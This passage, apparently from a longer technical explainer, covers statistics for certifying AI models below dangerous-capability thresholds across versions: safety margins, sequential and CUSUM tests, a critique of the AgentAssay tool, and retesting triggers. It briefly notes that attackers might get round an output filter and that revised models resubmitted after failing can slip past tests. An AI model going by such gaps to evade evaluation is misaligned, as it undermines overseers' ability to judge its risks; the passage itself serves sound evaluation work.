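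This works only if the old combinations are unchanged. An improved web browser, a longer time limit or a larger token budget can change the success rates of all 20. The team then has to retest them, unless it can show that the change makes success no more likely.

Some safeguards, such as a filter that only blocks finished answers, can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. A model that was below the threshold without such a filter is therefore still below it with the filter on. But a model found to be below the threshold with the filter on may be above it once an attacker gets round the filter. Adding a filter can also invalidate a certificate that a model is above a threshold for usefulness. For example, a hospital's model for drafting discharge letters might fall below its 95 percent threshold because the filter blocks legitimate medical details.

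### A new version and the safety margin

Results from the old version can't certify a new version by themselves. Those results are equally likely whether the new version succeeds 5 percent of the time or 50 percent, so any rule that uses only them will clear the new version equally often in both cases. If the rule has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a version that succeeds 50 percent of the time, it also has at most a 5 percent chance of clearing one that succeeds 5 percent of the time. To do better, the tester needs an assumption that links the two versions.

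The simplest assumption is that each update raises the success rate by at most c. If the tester has shown that the old version's rate is below γ − m, where γ is the threshold and m is a safety margin, then after k updates the rate is below γ − m + kc. The certificate therefore remains valid for m/c updates, rounded down. With a threshold of 20 percent, a margin of 6 points and an increase of at most 2 points per update, the tester must show that the original model's rate is below 14 percent, and the result covers three updates.

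The table compares the minimum expected number of trials for this test with the minimum for testing all four versions separately, at δ = 0.05. The figures are for the case where the success rate doesn't change.

| True success rate | Four tests against 20 percent | One test against 14 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 113 | 62 |
| 10 percent | 289 | 365 |

The margin saves trials only if the model is well below the threshold. The saving also depends on c, which the team has to justify.

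The team could estimate c from earlier updates. Measuring one change to within 2 percentage points either way, at success rates near 10 percent, takes about 1,700 trials of each version, while a fresh threshold test of the new version takes at least 72. Measuring c therefore makes sense only if the team can use the result for many later updates. Suppose the team has measured the rise from each of k past updates, and future updates are drawn from the same population. The chance that at least one of the next three exceeds the largest rise so far is at most 3/(k + 3). Lowering this bound to 5 percent requires measurements of 57 past updates, and the 5 percent is added to the error δ. Future updates may also be unlike past ones, especially if the developer changes its training method.

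A team with access to both sets of weights could instead compare the versions' outputs directly. If the total variation distance between their distributions over complete transcripts is at most 0.02, the success rate can't change by more than 2 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.0008 per transcript is enough to guarantee this. For a ten-token answer, that is an average of 0.00008 per token, which a very small change to the software might meet. For an agent run of 50,000 tokens, the limit is 0.000000016 per token, which ordinary retraining will almost certainly exceed.

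Published comparisons between versions are usually far too small to establish a limit. On a simulated network attack that AISI used in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) finished 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear about 37 percent of the time, given nine successes in total. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring the p-value below 0.05. An approximate 95 percent interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60, so these results don't support any useful value of c.

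Ten attempts can still inform a threshold decision. If the threshold were 20 percent and AISI had planned exactly ten attempts, a model at the threshold would have a 32 percent chance of succeeding at least three times and a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding at least six times. The newer checkpoint's results would therefore be strong evidence that it is above 20 percent, even though the comparison between versions is inconclusive. A team deciding about a new version usually learns more from testing it against the threshold than from comparing it with its predecessor.

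### Testing for regressions

Bhardwaj focuses mainly on regressions, where an update makes an agent worse at its job. AgentAssay returns pass, fail or inconclusive. In a software release process, a pass allows deployment if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person for review. The inconclusive result is an improvement on tools that return a pass or fail even when there is too little evidence.

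AgentAssay uses Wald's test to save trials. In its worked example, the test must detect a fall in an agent's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of falsely reporting a regression and a 10 percent chance of missing one. Bhardwaj reports an average of about 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has regressed, but the paper's own formulas give 54.4 and 53.5.

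| | Printed in the paper | From its formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trials at a 90 percent success rate | 52 | 54.4 |
| Expected trials at an 80 percent success rate | 34 | 53.5 |
| Fixed-size test | 109 | 190 |

The fixed-size formula counts the variance twice, as if the tester were comparing two versions. By the normal approximation, a fixed-size test of one version against these two rates needs about 102 trials. Wald's test therefore saves about 47 percent in either case, compared with the 52 and 69 percent in the paper.

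The saving reported in the experiments is larger, at 78 percent, from 100 trials to 22. But the agents passed every trial in that comparison, which is the easiest case for the sequential test. The result doesn't show how often the test would miss a regression, because none occurred. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation. He also recommends a maximum of 30 trials in routine use, which he says is enough to detect a fall of 15 percentage points. No test with at most 30 trials and a 5 percent false-alarm limit can detect a fall from 90 to 75 percent more than about 73 percent of the time.

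AgentAssay also compares *behavioural fingerprints*, which are lists of measurements such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how much the run cost. These can change while the success rate stays the same. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in 86 percent of tests, while comparing success rates alone detected none. The description of the experiment includes no deliberate change to the agents, so some or all of these detections may be false alarms. A team could still use a reliable fingerprint to detect when a provider has changed something, and then run a new threshold test.

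Regression tests can also miss a slow rise in a dangerous capability. If each update raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, five updates take a model from 10 percent to the 20 percent threshold. Detecting the first 2-point rise takes about 4,200 trials of each version, by Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions and with the error limits above, while detecting the full 10-point rise takes about 214. The team should therefore compare each new version with the threshold, or at least with the last version it fully tested.

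### Reusing the old version's results

AgentAssay's *warm start* counts results from an earlier version as evidence about the new one. In the example above, suppose the old version succeeded in all 20 of its trials. Each success multiplies the evidence for 90 percent over 80 percent by 1.125, so the new version starts with evidence of about 10.5 to 1. Passing requires 9.5 to 1, so the new version passes before it is tested, even if it would fail every trial.

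Bhardwaj states that the error limits hold provided that the success rates of the two versions differ by at most half the regression to be detected, or 5 points here. This is the limit c from the margin argument, and he doesn't explain how a tester would know it. He adds that if the condition is false, the error grows by at most a factor equal to the head start and remains small when the earlier test had no more than 20 trials. With 20 successes, that factor is 10.5. It raises the 5 percent limit to 53 percent and the 10 percent limit to more than 100 percent, which leaves no protection against missing a regression.

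AgentAssay reports a saving of 100 percent for its most extreme version, which reuses stored records for everything. But the paper's own theorem on stored records requires fresh runs of the new version to detect regressions.

A tester can safely use old results to plan the new test. Suppose the old version had a success rate of 5 percent. The tester starts with one dollar, puts half of it on the best bet for a model at 5 percent, and spreads the rest over bets for higher rates. If the new version is also at 5 percent, the tester clears it after at most about 39 trials on average, compared with 32 if the whole dollar had been on the right bet. If the new version is better than the old one, the tester may lose that half, but the error limit still holds. The tester can also use old results to choose which prompting methods to try first and to supply the predictions in prediction-assisted sampling,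 which uses trials of the new version to correct errors in those predictions.

### Watching for a change

If a model may change without notice, the tester can keep running trials and raise an alarm when the success rate rises above γ. An ordinary betting test is slow to detect the rise because it loses money while the model is safe. Suppose γ is 20 percent and the tester bets with λ = 1.25, as in the earlier nine-trial example. After 100 trials of a model with a 5 percent success rate, the tester has almost no money left. If the rate then jumps to 40 percent, the test needs about 257 more trials on average to reach 20 dollars.

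*CUSUM* (cumulative sum), a standard method of change detection, avoids this delay by never carrying losses forward. In betting terms, whenever the money falls below one dollar, the tester tops it up to one dollar before the next bet. The tester raises an alarm when the money reaches a level A. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this and related methods to data whose distribution the tester doesn't know, including bounded scores that are not independent and identically distributed.

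Ville's inequality no longer applies when the tester tops up the money, so the alarm level A needs a different justification. Suppose the tester adds a new dollar before every trial and keeps betting all the earlier money in the same way. While the model is at or below γ, the expected total after t trials is at most t dollars, because the tester has put in t dollars and no bet is profitable on average. The total is at least A when the alarm sounds, so the expected number of trials before a false alarm is at least A. The CUSUM money never exceeds this total, so it reaches A no sooner and has the same guarantee.

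This expected number is the *average run length*. The table shows roughly how many trials the alarm takes after a change, with γ = 20 percent and the best bet for each new rate.

| Average run length, at least | Rate rises to 40 percent | To 30 percent | To 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials | 66 | 245 | 936 |
| 10,000 trials | 88 | 327 | 1,248 |
| 100,000 trials | 110 | 409 | 1,560 |

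Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 22 trials to the delay in detecting a jump to 40 percent. Small changes take much longer to detect, as in any threshold test. At the lowest false-alarm rate, a team that can run ten trials a week would need more than six weeks to detect even the jump to 40 percent, and people could already be misusing the model during that time.

Controlling the average run length still allows an eventual false alarm, even if the model never changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some methods instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, though they often take longer to detect a change. One way is to divide a single dollar among all possible starting times, with a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) for bets that start at trial k. With a 5 percent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, this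 method takes about 161 trials to detect a jump to 40 percent at trial 1,000. The most successful of Zhou and colleagues' auditors also split its bets across starting times.

These alarms detect a rise above γ. A team that relies on a safety margin also needs to notice a rise from 5 to 12 percent, which uses up part of the margin without crossing the threshold. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a method for detecting a change from any unknown rate to any other. It compares an ordinary confidence sequence, which starts from the oldest result, with a *backward confidence sequence*, which starts from the newest and works back. If their intervals don't overlap, the rate has changed.

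### Error limits over a series of versions

Even if each certificate has an error limit of 5 percent, the chance of at least one mistake can grow over a developer's history. With 20 dangerous versions, the chance of clearing at least one can reach 64 percent, the same as the chance of a false alarm with 20 prompting methods. To claim that none of the developer's cleared models is above the threshold, the team needs an error limit that covers all of them together. For a claim about one version, that version's own limit is enough.

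If the team plans for 20 versions and wants an overall error limit of 5 percent, it can allow each version 0.25 percent. Clearing a model at 10 percent, with a threshold of 20 percent, then takes about 163 trials with the best bet instead of 82. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, version k can receive 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total. The tenth version then gets about 0.045 percent and takes about 210 trials. Each new version takes slightly more trials to clear than the last, which will be inconvenient for a developer that releases one every few weeks.

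An overall error limit matters most when a developer can revise a model after a failed test and submit it again. Suppose the true success rate stays exactly at the threshold through ten minor revisions, and each fresh test has a 5 percent chance of clearing the model. The chance that at least one revision passes is about 40 percent, although the model hasn't become any safer. Revisions made in response to a failed test should therefore share one error limit. The team shouldn't count evidence from one revision toward the next, since the revision may have changed the success rate.

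### Deciding when to test again

Testing every update is the safest policy, but it is often too expensive, so developers' safety frameworks have included rules for when to repeat an evaluation. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy at the time required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

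These triggers limit how much work goes into a model between tests, but the margin argument relies on a limit on how much the success rate can rise. Nobody has established a general conversion from one to the other. For example, a fourfold increase in compute might hardly affect a task that the model fails for lack of a tool, while a small amount of fine-tuning on the right examples might enable the model to do it.

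A trigger for retesting also has to measure change since the last full test. Eight updates that each raise effective compute by 20 percent together raise it more than fourfold, but they would never set off a fourfold trigger if the developer compared each version only with the one before it.

Retesting triggers based on compute or time also miss changes outside the model itself. A team should test again when it adds tools, raises the token budget or removes a safeguard, and when a new elicitation method works on a similar model. The old result still holds for the methods the team tried, but anyone who relied on it to judge what attackers could do needs a new test that includes the new method.
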